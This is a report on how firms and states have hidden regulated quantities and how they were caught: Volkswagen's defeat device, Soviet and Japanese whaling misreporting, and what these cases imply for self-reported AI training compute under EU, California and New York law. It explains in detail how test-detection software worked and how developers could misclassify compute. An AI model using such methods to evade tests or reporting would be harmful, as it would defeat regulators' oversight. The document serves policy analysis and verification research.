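# How firms and states have hidden regulated quantities, how they were found out, and what this implies for AI training compute

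## What does it mean to conceal a regulated quantity?

Concealing a regulated quantity means deliberately misreporting an amount that a law, treaty or market rule limits or requires someone to report, or leaving it out of the record. The amount might be the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust, the tonnes of fish in a ship's hold, a state's plutonium, a company's costs or the cash in its bank accounts. Under most such rules, the official figure starts as a report by the party whose conduct it describes. Firms and governments have exploited this many times, in some cases for decades before anyone could prove it.

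Training compute has recently become a regulated quantity. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (each is roughly one addition or multiplication). The European Union has attached legal duties to it since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In all three places, developers calculate the figure themselves.

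### Why regulators accept self-reports

Regulators rely on self-reports mostly because the regulated party already measures the quantity. A ship's crew sees every catch and a chemical plant weighs what it makes, while an inspectorate would need a person on every deck and at every gate to get the same information first-hand. Outside measurement can also expose secrets unrelated to the rule. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on how outsiders might check claims about AI, warns that even the location or capacity of a computing facility can reveal strategically sensitive information. Self-reports also create liability, because a firm that signs a false figure gives prosecutors a document they would not have if it had never been required to report.

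Compute fits this pattern closely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act, justify measuring compute partly on the ground that developers can estimate it fairly easily. The number combines the size of the model with the amount of training data, and developers allocate their chips before a run begins, so they know roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

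The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks inside chips to take a few years to develop and install, so any early scheme would have to start with self-reports, cryptographic audit trails or both. It also says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Both points seem right, and for now regulators have to rely on numbers they cannot easily check.

### Four forms of concealment

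The simplest way to conceal a regulated quantity is to report a false number. For example, a skipper lands ten tonnes of cod and logs six. The skipper can fish openly because only the record is false, and the lie goes undetected as long as nobody compares the record with other evidence of the catch.

Reclassification means recording a real amount under a false heading. The regulated figure is then wrong, but the total is still correct, so someone who only checks the totals will not detect it. WorldCom, an American telephone company, did this when it booked everyday operating costs as long-term investments.

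An undeclared site is a facility that should be on the inspectors' list but is not. Before 1991, Iraq did much of its uranium enrichment work at sites it had not declared to nuclear inspectors. Checking the declared sites more carefully does little to reveal undeclared ones, since every figure about the declared sites may be accurate.

A firm can also hide a regulated quantity by changing behaviour during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected the laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. None of the three compute laws puts a meter on the training run, so AI developers currently have no such test to cheat, although the tamper-detecting power meters that the UN board discusses would create one.

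Each form of concealment calls for a different method of detection. A second, independent record can expose a false number, but finding reclassification requires reading the individual entries and asking what they were for. Finding an undeclared site requires a search. A product that complies only during tests can be caught by measuring it in ordinary use.

Concealment is different from making an honest mistake or arranging one's affairs to stay outside a rule. A developer who stops a training run just short of a legal threshold, for example, avoids the duty without hiding anything. The three are harder to tell apart when the reporting party chooses its own method of calculation, as it does with compute.

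### How concealment comes to light

The detection channel is the route by which a concealment first becomes visible to outsiders. Six are worth telling apart:

- An insider is someone with direct knowledge from within the organisation, whether an employee, a contractor or a defector. Example: a bookkeeper hands a prosecutor the second set of ledgers.
- A physical trace is a material effect of the hidden activity that outsiders can measure, such as a gas, an isotope, heat or a building. Example: a satellite image shows a warm roof on a factory that its owner says is shut.
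- A statistical anomaly is a pattern in the reported figures that honest reporting would be unlikely to produce. Example: a fleet's catch comes to 99% of its quota every month for six years.
- An independent measurement is a fresh reading of the regulated quantity itself by someone who does not answer to the reporting party. Example: a laboratory buys a tin of paint in a shop and tests it for lead.
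- An audit is a check of the records by someone with a right to see them. Example: an accountant writes to the bank and learns that the account is empty.
- An accident is an unplanned event that forces the activity into view. Example: a warehouse burns down and the fire brigade finds what was in it.

Physical traces and independent measurements can look alike. The warm roof is only a trace, since it shows that the factory is running but not how much it makes, while the paint test measures the number that the manufacturer had to report. Channels can also overlap. An employee's tip may send the auditors to the right ledger, and the official account may then credit the audit, although the credit belongs to the employee if we go by what came first.

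For AI, the UN board lists four ways of checking a developer's claims: human-led audits, software that keeps records which are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it has done, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Audits and whistleblowing are old methods. The software and hardware would provide independent measurements if the developer could not tamper with them, but experts disagree widely about whether that is achievable. The board reports estimates for hardware checks good enough to satisfy rival states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

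### Detection lag

Suppose a factory starts to under-report its emissions in 2001. A neighbour complains to a newspaper in 2004. In 2009 a laboratory publishes readings that are inconsistent with the reported figures, and in 2012 the company admits the fraud. The concealment could be said to have lasted three, eight or eleven years, depending on which of these events counts as its end.

Of the three dates, first suspicion is the earliest on which an outsider is on record as doubting the figures. Suspicion takes little evidence, and many suspicions turn out to be wrong. Strong evidence is the date when somebody first holds material that is hard to reconcile with honest reporting. Confirmation is the date of an admission, a finding by a court or regulator, or an inspection that settles the matter.

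Detection lag is the time from the start of concealment to its confirmation, so the factory's lag is eleven years, with the date of first suspicion noted beside it. Confirmation is the better end point because people can usually agree on when it happened, whereas the date of first suspicion depends on whose doubts somebody wrote down. But the lag combines two delays that usually have different causes. If nobody suspected anything for a long time, either the concealment was good or nobody was looking. A long delay between suspicion and confirmation more often means that outsiders had no access or that the authorities did not act.

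### How to calculate training compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, over and over across a large body of data. One way to total the arithmetic starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The share of peak, or utilisation, falls well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take a run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

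20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The peak in this example is realistic. The European Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, in one of its worked examples.

The other way to estimate compute is from the model's size and the amount of training data. For a dense transformer, the most common design of large language model, compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a fragment of text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four to work out the adjustment. A model with 500 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the hardware figure above. Someone with access to both the hardware and the model details can check one estimate against the other.

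### What the three laws require

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set theirs at 10^26 operations. The example run uses about six times the EU threshold and about 62% of the American one. The same cluster would cross the EU threshold after about two weeks and the American one after about 145 days.

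| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| Who calculates the figure | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Must the developer file it? | Yes, with the Commission | No | Not under the statute itself |
| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | Duty to report | 15 days | 72 hours |
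| Example run of 6.2 × 10^25 | Over the threshold | Under | Under |

The number itself reaches a regulator only in the EU. A developer must estimate its total before the main training run starts. It must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures (6.2 × 10^25 for the example run) and describes how the developer arrived at it. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", so the developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk and, since 2 August 2026, impose a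 fine.

The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose training actually used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

The rules on what to count probably leave more room for concealment than the margin does. As a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer threw away. But a developer may leave out evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. It may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers, and of the parent models used in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. There are decent reasons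 for these exclusions, but a developer could use any of them to misclassify compute that belongs in the total, much as WorldCom misclassified its costs. Even an outsider who knew exactly how much computing the company had done would not see the misclassification.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the 10^25 threshold should still apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, has a larger enforcement role. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission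 had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments.

California uses the compute total only to decide which developers the law covers. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A covered developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model (its release date, languages, intended uses and so on), report critical safety incidents, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A covered developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. None of these documents has to include the compute total. A developer that wrongly puts its total below 10^26 files nothing, so a false total in California would most likely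 never appear in a filing.

The penalties would not deter a developer at this scale. They apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Reaching 10^26 operations on the example cluster would take about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

The statute gives insiders more help, but its specific whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule training jobs would know the real compute total, but they may well fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation.

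New York copies California's definition and most of its duties, and also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement must include names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The penalty for a missing statement or uncorrected false information is $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

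Either state could move closer to the European model. The New York office that runs the scheme decides what else the disclosure statement must contain, so it could probably ask for compute figures without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The Legislature told the department to consider "external verifiability" and to aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can check.

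## How did Volkswagen cheat emissions tests, and who caught it?

Between 2009 and 2015 the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that ran the full pollution controls only during official tests, which the cars passed year after year. In 2013 a university team measured the cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment, but the company did not admit to cheating until more than two years later.

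Much of what we know about events inside Volkswagen comes from the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company, which pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. Volkswagen accepted the agreement's statement of facts as true, but the document was negotiated, and the supervisors it describes all ranked below the management board. It is therefore better evidence of what engineers did than of how far up the company people knew about it.

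### How engine software recognises a test

Regulators test a new model in a laboratory, on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km, at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish the profile so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. But engineers can also use it to work out exactly what the car's sensors will register during a test.

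A modern engine computer already tracks speed, distance, temperature and air pressure for ordinary reasons, so a cheat needs no extra hardware. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's version from the software itself and from technical documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. It sat in an engine computer made by Bosch, under the innocuous label "acoustic condition", and worked roughly like this:

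1. When the engine started, the computer checked that temperatures and air pressure fell within broad limits. Most ordinary starts met them.
2. It began timing once the car passed a set speed, and kept track of the distance covered.
3. For each test cycle, the software held two curves, giving the least and the most distance that a car following that cycle could have covered at any moment. If the car strayed outside the pair, the computer ruled out that cycle for the rest of the journey.
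4. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the computer switched to its settings for normal driving.

A driver doing 110 km/h on a motorway covers about 18 km in ten minutes, which is more than the city cycle covers in 31 minutes, so the computer could rule that cycle out early in the trip. In heavy traffic, the distance covered would instead fall below the lower curve. Of the documents that Contag and colleagues examined, those from 2005 and 2006 contain no such curves, those from 2007 contain five pairs, and those from 2009 contain seven. Later software had ten pairs.

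The design favoured test mode whenever it was unclear whether the car was being tested. This makes sense because high emissions in the laboratory would expose the cheating, while using test mode on the road would only cause some extra wear and fuel use.

In road mode, the software could change how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated, among other things. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, when it was required to last 120,000. On the larger 3-litre engines, Audi's software cut the dose of a urea solution that neutralises nitrogen oxides. A full dose would have needed a bigger tank and left less room in the boot.

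In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on the road, so they decided to start the cars in road mode and switch only when the software recognised a test. They also made the software check the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Contag and colleagues found that in software from December 2014, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled out some of the test profiles.

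### What the code shows, and what a tailpipe test cannot

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that scans engine software for pairs of curves and compares them with the published test cycles. They ran it on Volkswagen group software from a company repair portal and from tuning sites. Of the 926 software images (their detailed results give 924), 406 contained a potential defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile.

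The 44% figure counts software versions, not cars, and the collection was not a random sample, so it doesn't show what share of Volkswagen's diesels cheated. Code that recognises a test also affects emissions only if something else in the engine responds to it. The stronger finding is that the researchers confirmed in 247 images that the result of the check influenced the exhaust recirculation settings.

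The researchers describe official emissions testing as black-box testing, in which the examiner measures the exhaust without looking at how the car produces it. They argue that such a test has almost no chance of finding a device designed to cheat it. This seems right, because the car really does run cleanly during the test, and a more accurate gas analyser would only confirm that. To find such a device, a regulator has to vary the test conditions, measure somewhere else or read the car's code.

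Reading the code has limits too. The search program took less than two minutes per image on average, but it looked for a type of device that the researchers already understood. It could not have found the much cruder device they found by hand in a Fiat 500X, a timer that did not compare anything with a test cycle. Once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test, the software less frequently cleaned the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels ran emission controls only for laboratory tests. The researchers could study either device only because confidential documents had leaked to hobbyists.

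### How a road test exposed the cars

By the early 2010s, researchers in Europe had found that many diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the laboratory limits suggested. Staff at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, expected diesels sold under the stricter American limits to do better. To find out, and with no intention of catching Volkswagen, the ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University who had long experience of measuring exhaust from moving vehicles.

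In 2013 the West Virginia team drove three diesel cars around California with analysers on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagen models met the standard when tested on rollers. The BMW stayed broadly within the limit on the road except on a hilly rural route, which made it much less likely that faulty equipment or the general harshness of road driving explained the high Volkswagen readings. The highest Volkswagen readings given in the Department of Justice agreement are about 40 times the limit, a little above the university's ranges.

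Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. By late April, a task force had briefed a supervisor on the fines the company could face if regulators found the software. Managers still chose to hide it while appearing to cooperate. In October, the company's engineers told California officials that driving patterns and technical issues explained the readings.

The officials belonged to the California Air Resources Board, which certifies cars for sale in the state. Working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the board ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In December 2014 Volkswagen began a recall, telling regulators and customers that a software update would improve the cars. The update also included the steering-wheel check, which made the device better at recognising a test. When California retested recalled cars in the spring of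 2015, their emissions were still too high. The state also varied the laboratory cycle by running one part of it repeatedly, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on.

Regulators then threatened to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that kept the device hidden, for use at a meeting with California officials the next day. At the meeting, an employee explained that some of the 2-litre cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. The employee did so "in direct contravention of instructions from supervisors", according to the plea agreement. Volkswagen had never told American regulators this.

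On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted to both agencies that the 2-litre cars had a defeat device, while giving the false impression that he had only recently found out. The EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

The admission covered only the smaller engine. In January 2015 California had refused to approve the 2016 models with the 3-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's employees falsely assured the state of this on 24 March. California took their word and approved the cars the next day, even though the same corporate group was already under investigation. Audi admitted to one defeat device in the 3-litre engines in November 2015, less than three weeks after Volkswagen had publicly denied that they contained any forbidden software. It admitted to more in July 2016.

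The plea agreement dates the conspiracy from about May 2006, a little over nine years before Volkswagen's first admission. The cars had been on sale for more than six years by then. Most of that time passed before anyone is known to have measured their emissions on an American road. After the results reached Volkswagen, confirmation took another 18 months, mainly because the company kept offering technical excuses that regulators had to test. Independent measurement exposed the cheating, and although an employee who spoke in August 2015 sped up the confession, investigators already had strong evidence.

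### Why the official checks had shown nothing

American rules also required manufacturers to borrow cars from customers and test them again, and the EPA tested some itself. But these checks used the same rollers and published cycles as the tests on new cars, so the software could recognise them too. They were a sensible way to find out whether pollution controls wore out with age, but close to useless against deliberate cheating.

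The certification paperwork also failed to expose the cheating. Applicants had to describe and justify every device that adjusted the emission controls in response to temperature, speed or similar signals. Volkswagen explained its technology to regulators in detail but left out the device it used to cheat the tests.

Regulators had some reason to expect this kind of cheating. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran a more polluting fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. Official tests at the time ran with it off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars (Contag et al.). American regulators also already used portable emissions analysers on heavy trucks, but not routinely on passenger cars.

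### Why did no insider come forward?

Several engineers objected. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's original function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not go into the American cars in that form. That autumn, engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them at a November meeting to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Another angry meeting in October 2007 had the same outcome. In 2012, when engineers explained to two supervisors why parts were failing, both supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software.

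People at a second company, the Berlin engineering firm IAV, also knew about the cheating and helped write the code. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, one of its engineers agreed to help design the device in November 2006, and staff from both firms travelled to California to check that it worked. An IAV manager understood its purpose by 2008 at the latest. He told his employees to continue the work and had Volkswagen's requests about the software go through him.

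Neither agreement explains why nobody went to the authorities, so any answer is partly a guess. IAV had a commercial reason to keep quiet, since Volkswagen owned half of it and was its largest customer. The Volkswagen engineers who objected took the matter to their superiors, who had the power to overrule them. Volkswagen had a whistleblower system, which it reorganised after the scandal, but the agreed facts give no sign that anybody used it to report the device.

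Complicity was probably the main reason employees kept quiet. An engineer who had worked on the software for a year could not report it without confessing. Events just before the September admission fit this explanation. An in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and suggested that they check their files. Several took this as a hint to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, partly to protect themselves. Only one employee is on record as having defied the company and told regulators about the cheating that summer.

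The case is evidence that a secret can stay hidden for years even when many engineers at two companies share it. This one lasted about nine years, and outsiders found it first.

### Does a gap between test and road prove cheating?

After Volkswagen confessed, other manufacturers whose diesels were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory also came under suspicion. About 1.6 million people brought claims in England against a range of carmakers. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's summary of its 10 July judgment, reports the result of the first trial on liability. The trial covered sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, and the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the allegations.

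The definition of a defeat device decided the case. Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it does, so showing that the controls worked less well outside the test was not enough. Both sides agreed that the legal limit for the laboratory test did not apply on the road.

Emissions controls may work less well for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as protecting the engine from damage. The court found that road and laboratory measurements were hard to interpret, and that no method for isolating the effect of a single engine setting was entirely satisfactory.

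The judge did find against manufacturers over a device that controlled coolant temperature in some Mercedes cars, which the company removed in a December 2015 update, and over a fuel-injection strategy in some older Peugeot and Citroën models. However, the judge found that the Mercedes device did not make the emission controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

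Volkswagen was not a defendant in this trial. An English judge had already ruled against it in an earlier case brought by 86,000 motorists, as Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests* reported. Its rivals argue that their cars are fundamentally different. On the evidence, the difference is that Volkswagen's case involved more than a gap between test and road emissions. Its software stored the shape of the official test cycles, a supposed fix sharpened the detection, and the company finally confessed. The gap helped investigators decide where to look, but alone it would have been consistent with either cheating or lawful tuning that made the car perform better in tests than elsewhere.

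But the definition of a defeat device mattered a great deal to the judgment. The court said in its summary that, under a broader definition, it would have found defeat devices in cars from all five carmakers. The American definition is broader in this way. It covers any device that weakens emissions controls in normal driving without an accepted justification, whether or not the device detects a test. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants with an interest in the outcome, says that the judge declined to follow several key rulings of the EU's top court and that British law now differs from that of much of Europe.

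The definition may still change. Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). That left them to apply directly to the Court of Appeal, which their lawyers say they intend to do (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The ruling also applies to roughly 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers. The parties are still arguing over compensation for the few findings in the claimants' favor, and Mercedes says its customers lost no money (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

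## How were false whaling and fishing figures exposed?

Engineers could expose Volkswagen by driving its cars with an analyser on board. Whale and fish catches are harder to check, because by the time a ship reaches port its crew may have boiled whales down for oil or frozen and sold the fish. People who doubted the official figures had to look for other evidence, such as secret logbooks, odd patterns in the reported numbers, sales records and satellite images.

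The Soviet Union ran one of the largest known frauds of this kind. It reported killing 185,778 whales in the Antarctic, but its fleets killed at least 338,336. Worldwide, they killed almost 180,000 more whales than they reported. The false reporting began in 1948, two years after the Soviet Union signed the convention that governs whaling. A Russian official first admitted it in 1993.

The convention's governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), limited total catches, protected some species altogether, and banned the killing of small whales and nursing mothers. Each country reported its own catch, including the species, sex and length of every whale. The figures below are for the Antarctic and come from Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell's *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011), which draws on declassified reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists.

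| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Fin whales are the exception because crews could legally hunt them. Ships had to account for the oil they brought home, so officials recorded some humpbacks as fin whales. The difference between the two totals, about 153,000 whales, therefore slightly understates the deception. For only the species that the Soviet Union under-reported, the difference is about 161,000.

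### Why Soviet inspectors did not stop it

State planners in Moscow gave each fleet production targets. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting a target and 60% for beating it by a fifth, although Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one fleet that beat its target by that much over a whole year. The planners often set the next year's target at the current year's output, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. They measured output mainly by the weight of whales caught, and rotten carcasses that crews threw back into the sea still counted.

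The fleets could not have met these targets legally. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) quotes a secret Soviet report from 1961, according to which 60% of the Antarctic catch was illegal.

The IWC required every fleet to carry a national inspector, but the ministry that ran the whaling also appointed and paid him. One inspection team described its main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing the number of violations. A few inspectors seem to have tried to enforce the rules. In 1968 one of them cabled Moscow that his fleet was killing bowhead whales, a protected species, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain carried on for two more weeks, until the ministry told him to stop.

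The inspector's report for that season listed 869 illegal kills. The ministry imposed 91 fines on 21 people, which came to about 73 roubles per person. Average pay in one whaling fleet a few years earlier was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses. The typical offender therefore lost around 2% of a year's pay, far less than the bonus for meeting the plan.

Inspectors also helped falsify the data. Every day or week, the inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" the catch records. They deleted nursing mothers and calves, recorded protected whales as legal ones, and added half a metre or a metre to whales that were slightly too short. They left in a few violations to make the record look realistic. The ministry then combined the fleets' figures, probably to keep the total within the Soviet quota, and sent them abroad.

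### Suspicion without proof

Other whaling nations suspected the Soviet Union of cheating almost from the start. In the early 1950s people in the industry talked about it openly, mostly because they had seen Soviet ships hunting out of season. A prominent British whaler tried to organise a boycott of the IWC's 1954 meeting in Moscow. The evidence was still thin, and some of the suspicion may have been Cold War distrust.

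Suspicion that the Soviet Union was underreporting its catch became much stronger in the early 1960s. The country doubled its Antarctic fleets from two to four while agreeing to take only a fifth of the total catch, which two fleets could easily have caught. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed so quickly that the shore whaling stations there had to close. We now know that Soviet fleets had killed almost 25,000 humpbacks south of these countries in two seasons.

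Whale tags also provided some physical evidence of false reporting. Biologists at the time fired numbered tags into whales and relied on whalers to return them. Soviet fleets returned two tags that had been fired into humpbacks, but reported that one came from a sperm whale and the other from a fin whale. An Australian scientist, Chittleborough, pointed out the discrepancy in 1965 without naming the country, but nobody followed it up.

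The reported Soviet figures also looked wrong to three independent scientists whom the IWC had asked to assess the Antarctic stocks. In other countries' data, average whale length and the catch for a given amount of effort were both falling steadily, as expected when whales are running out. Sidney Holt, one of the three, said the Soviet figures were "all over the place", and the group left most of them out of its analysis. A Soviet fleet captain, Alexey Solyanik, advised Holt not to waste too much time trying to make sense of them.

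The long delay in exposing Soviet cheating was due more to politics than to a lack of clues. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the IWC knew the Soviet Union was cheating but probably had little idea of the scale. The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and Norwegian whalers who discussed the matter in 1960 feared that an open accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreement.

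### How the true counts survived

In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin on ecology and health, told a conference of marine mammal scientists that the Soviet Union had falsified its whaling figures. The introduction to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, describes the speech, to an audience of 1,500, as a national confession. Yablokov had also spoken to Robert Brownell, an American government biologist. According to NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015), Brownell then enlisted former Soviet whale biologists to compile the real figures.

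They could do this because the Soviet Union had falsified the data it sent abroad but kept largely true records at home. Scientists needed accurate measurements to predict where the whales would be, and planners needed to know what the fleets had produced. Biologists on board therefore recorded every whale on a card known as a passport. Regulations required the institutes to destroy the cards after a few months, and they mostly did. But Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist who had served as an inspector, secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years of one fleet's catch. He apparently did so for scientific reasons, because he thought destroying original data was an unacceptable waste.

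Ivashchenko later found many of the missing North Pacific reports in a public archive in Vladivostok. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell's *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013) puts the minimum number of whales killed there between 1948 and 1979 at 190,183, against about 169,600 reported. The minimum for North Pacific right whales was 681, against 11 reported, and NOAA Fisheries has since raised it to 762.

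These corrected totals are good but not perfect, partly because even some of the secret reports contain false figures. The production report for the Dalniy Vostok fleet's 1967 season lists 267 humpbacks and no right whales, while the scientists and inspectors counted 36 humpbacks and 132 right whales. The researchers trusted the scientists and inspectors, after checking with people who had worked on the fleets. For some years, the researchers had no true record and had to estimate the catch.

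Insiders supplied the decisive evidence, but it came too late to protect the whales, because large-scale illegal whaling had ended two decades before Yablokov spoke. Confirmation came 45 years after the fraud began and about four decades after the first recorded suspicions. Revealing the true figures was a crime in the Soviet Union, but by 1993 the country had dissolved and could no longer prosecute anyone for it.

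The false data had misled the IWC. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported many of them as males, which grow much bigger. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 to shift the hunt towards females, which were in fact more depleted.

### Whale lengths that bunched at the legal limit

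The recovered Soviet records also allowed researchers to test Japan's figures. Japanese factory ships hunted sperm whales in the same waters, and until 1972 the minimum length for both countries was 11.6 metres. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) compared the lengths that Japan reported for the Southern Hemisphere with the true lengths from the Soviet fleet whose records Tormosov had saved.

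| Female sperm whales | Number | 11.6 m or longer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, as reported, 1960–71 | 5,799 | 5,686 | 98.1% |
| Soviet fleet, true records, 1960–71 | 5,536 | 153 | 2.8% |
| Japan, as reported, 1972–79 | 1,665 | 152 | 9.1% |
| Soviet fleet, true records, 1972–75 | 4,153 | 171 | 4.1% |

Of the Japanese females from the first period, 5,133 (88.5%) were recorded as between 11.6 metres, the legal minimum, and 12.0 metres long. Only 16 were recorded in the half-metre just below the minimum. Animal lengths normally follow a rough bell curve, as they do in the Soviet records, and no natural population would have nearly nine-tenths of its members in a 50-centimetre band starting at the legal minimum.

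The Japanese crews are unlikely to have produced these figures just by choosing larger whales. Their gunners would have had to judge the length of a moving, mostly submerged animal correctly 98% of the time. Soviet crews also wanted big whales, because their targets depended on weight, but they found very few females of legal size.

A comparison of Japanese and Soviet catches in the North Pacific gives even clearer evidence of false reporting. In August 1969, two Japanese fleets worked an area that three Soviet fleets had already been hunting. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) found that the Japanese fleets reported catching 461 female whales in 14 days, 454 of them of legal size. One of the Soviet fleets killed 250 females in the same area that month and recorded only 8 of legal size.

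The drop in reported lengths after 1972 is weaker evidence of false reporting than it looks, because two things changed that year. International observers came aboard, and the IWC cut the minimum length from 11.6 metres to 9.2. The share of females in the Japanese catch reported at or above 11.6 metres fell from 98.1% to 9.1%. But under the new minimum, whalers no longer had any reason to report a 10-metre whale as 11.6 metres, and honest crews that had been sparing smaller females could now legally kill them. Either effect could have lowered the share even without observers. The case for false reporting therefore rests mainly on the earlier bunching of lengths and the comparison with Soviet catches in the same waters.

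By this report's definitions, the Japanese case has strong evidence but no confirmation. Retired staff and biologists preserved true records from Japan's coastal whaling stations, which showed that those stations had falsified their figures. Nobody has produced similar records from the factory ships. The closest evidence is the opinion of Toshio Kasuya, a Japanese biologist who worked on the ships and believes that the crews changed the recorded whale lengths.

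In 1964 the IWC's own scientists complained that suspiciously many whales were reported at exactly the minimum length or just above it. But they had no true lengths to compare with, and the commission was unwilling to act. Looking for such a cluster would also have been much less likely to catch someone who invented lengths with a natural-looking spread.

### Cheating with observers on board

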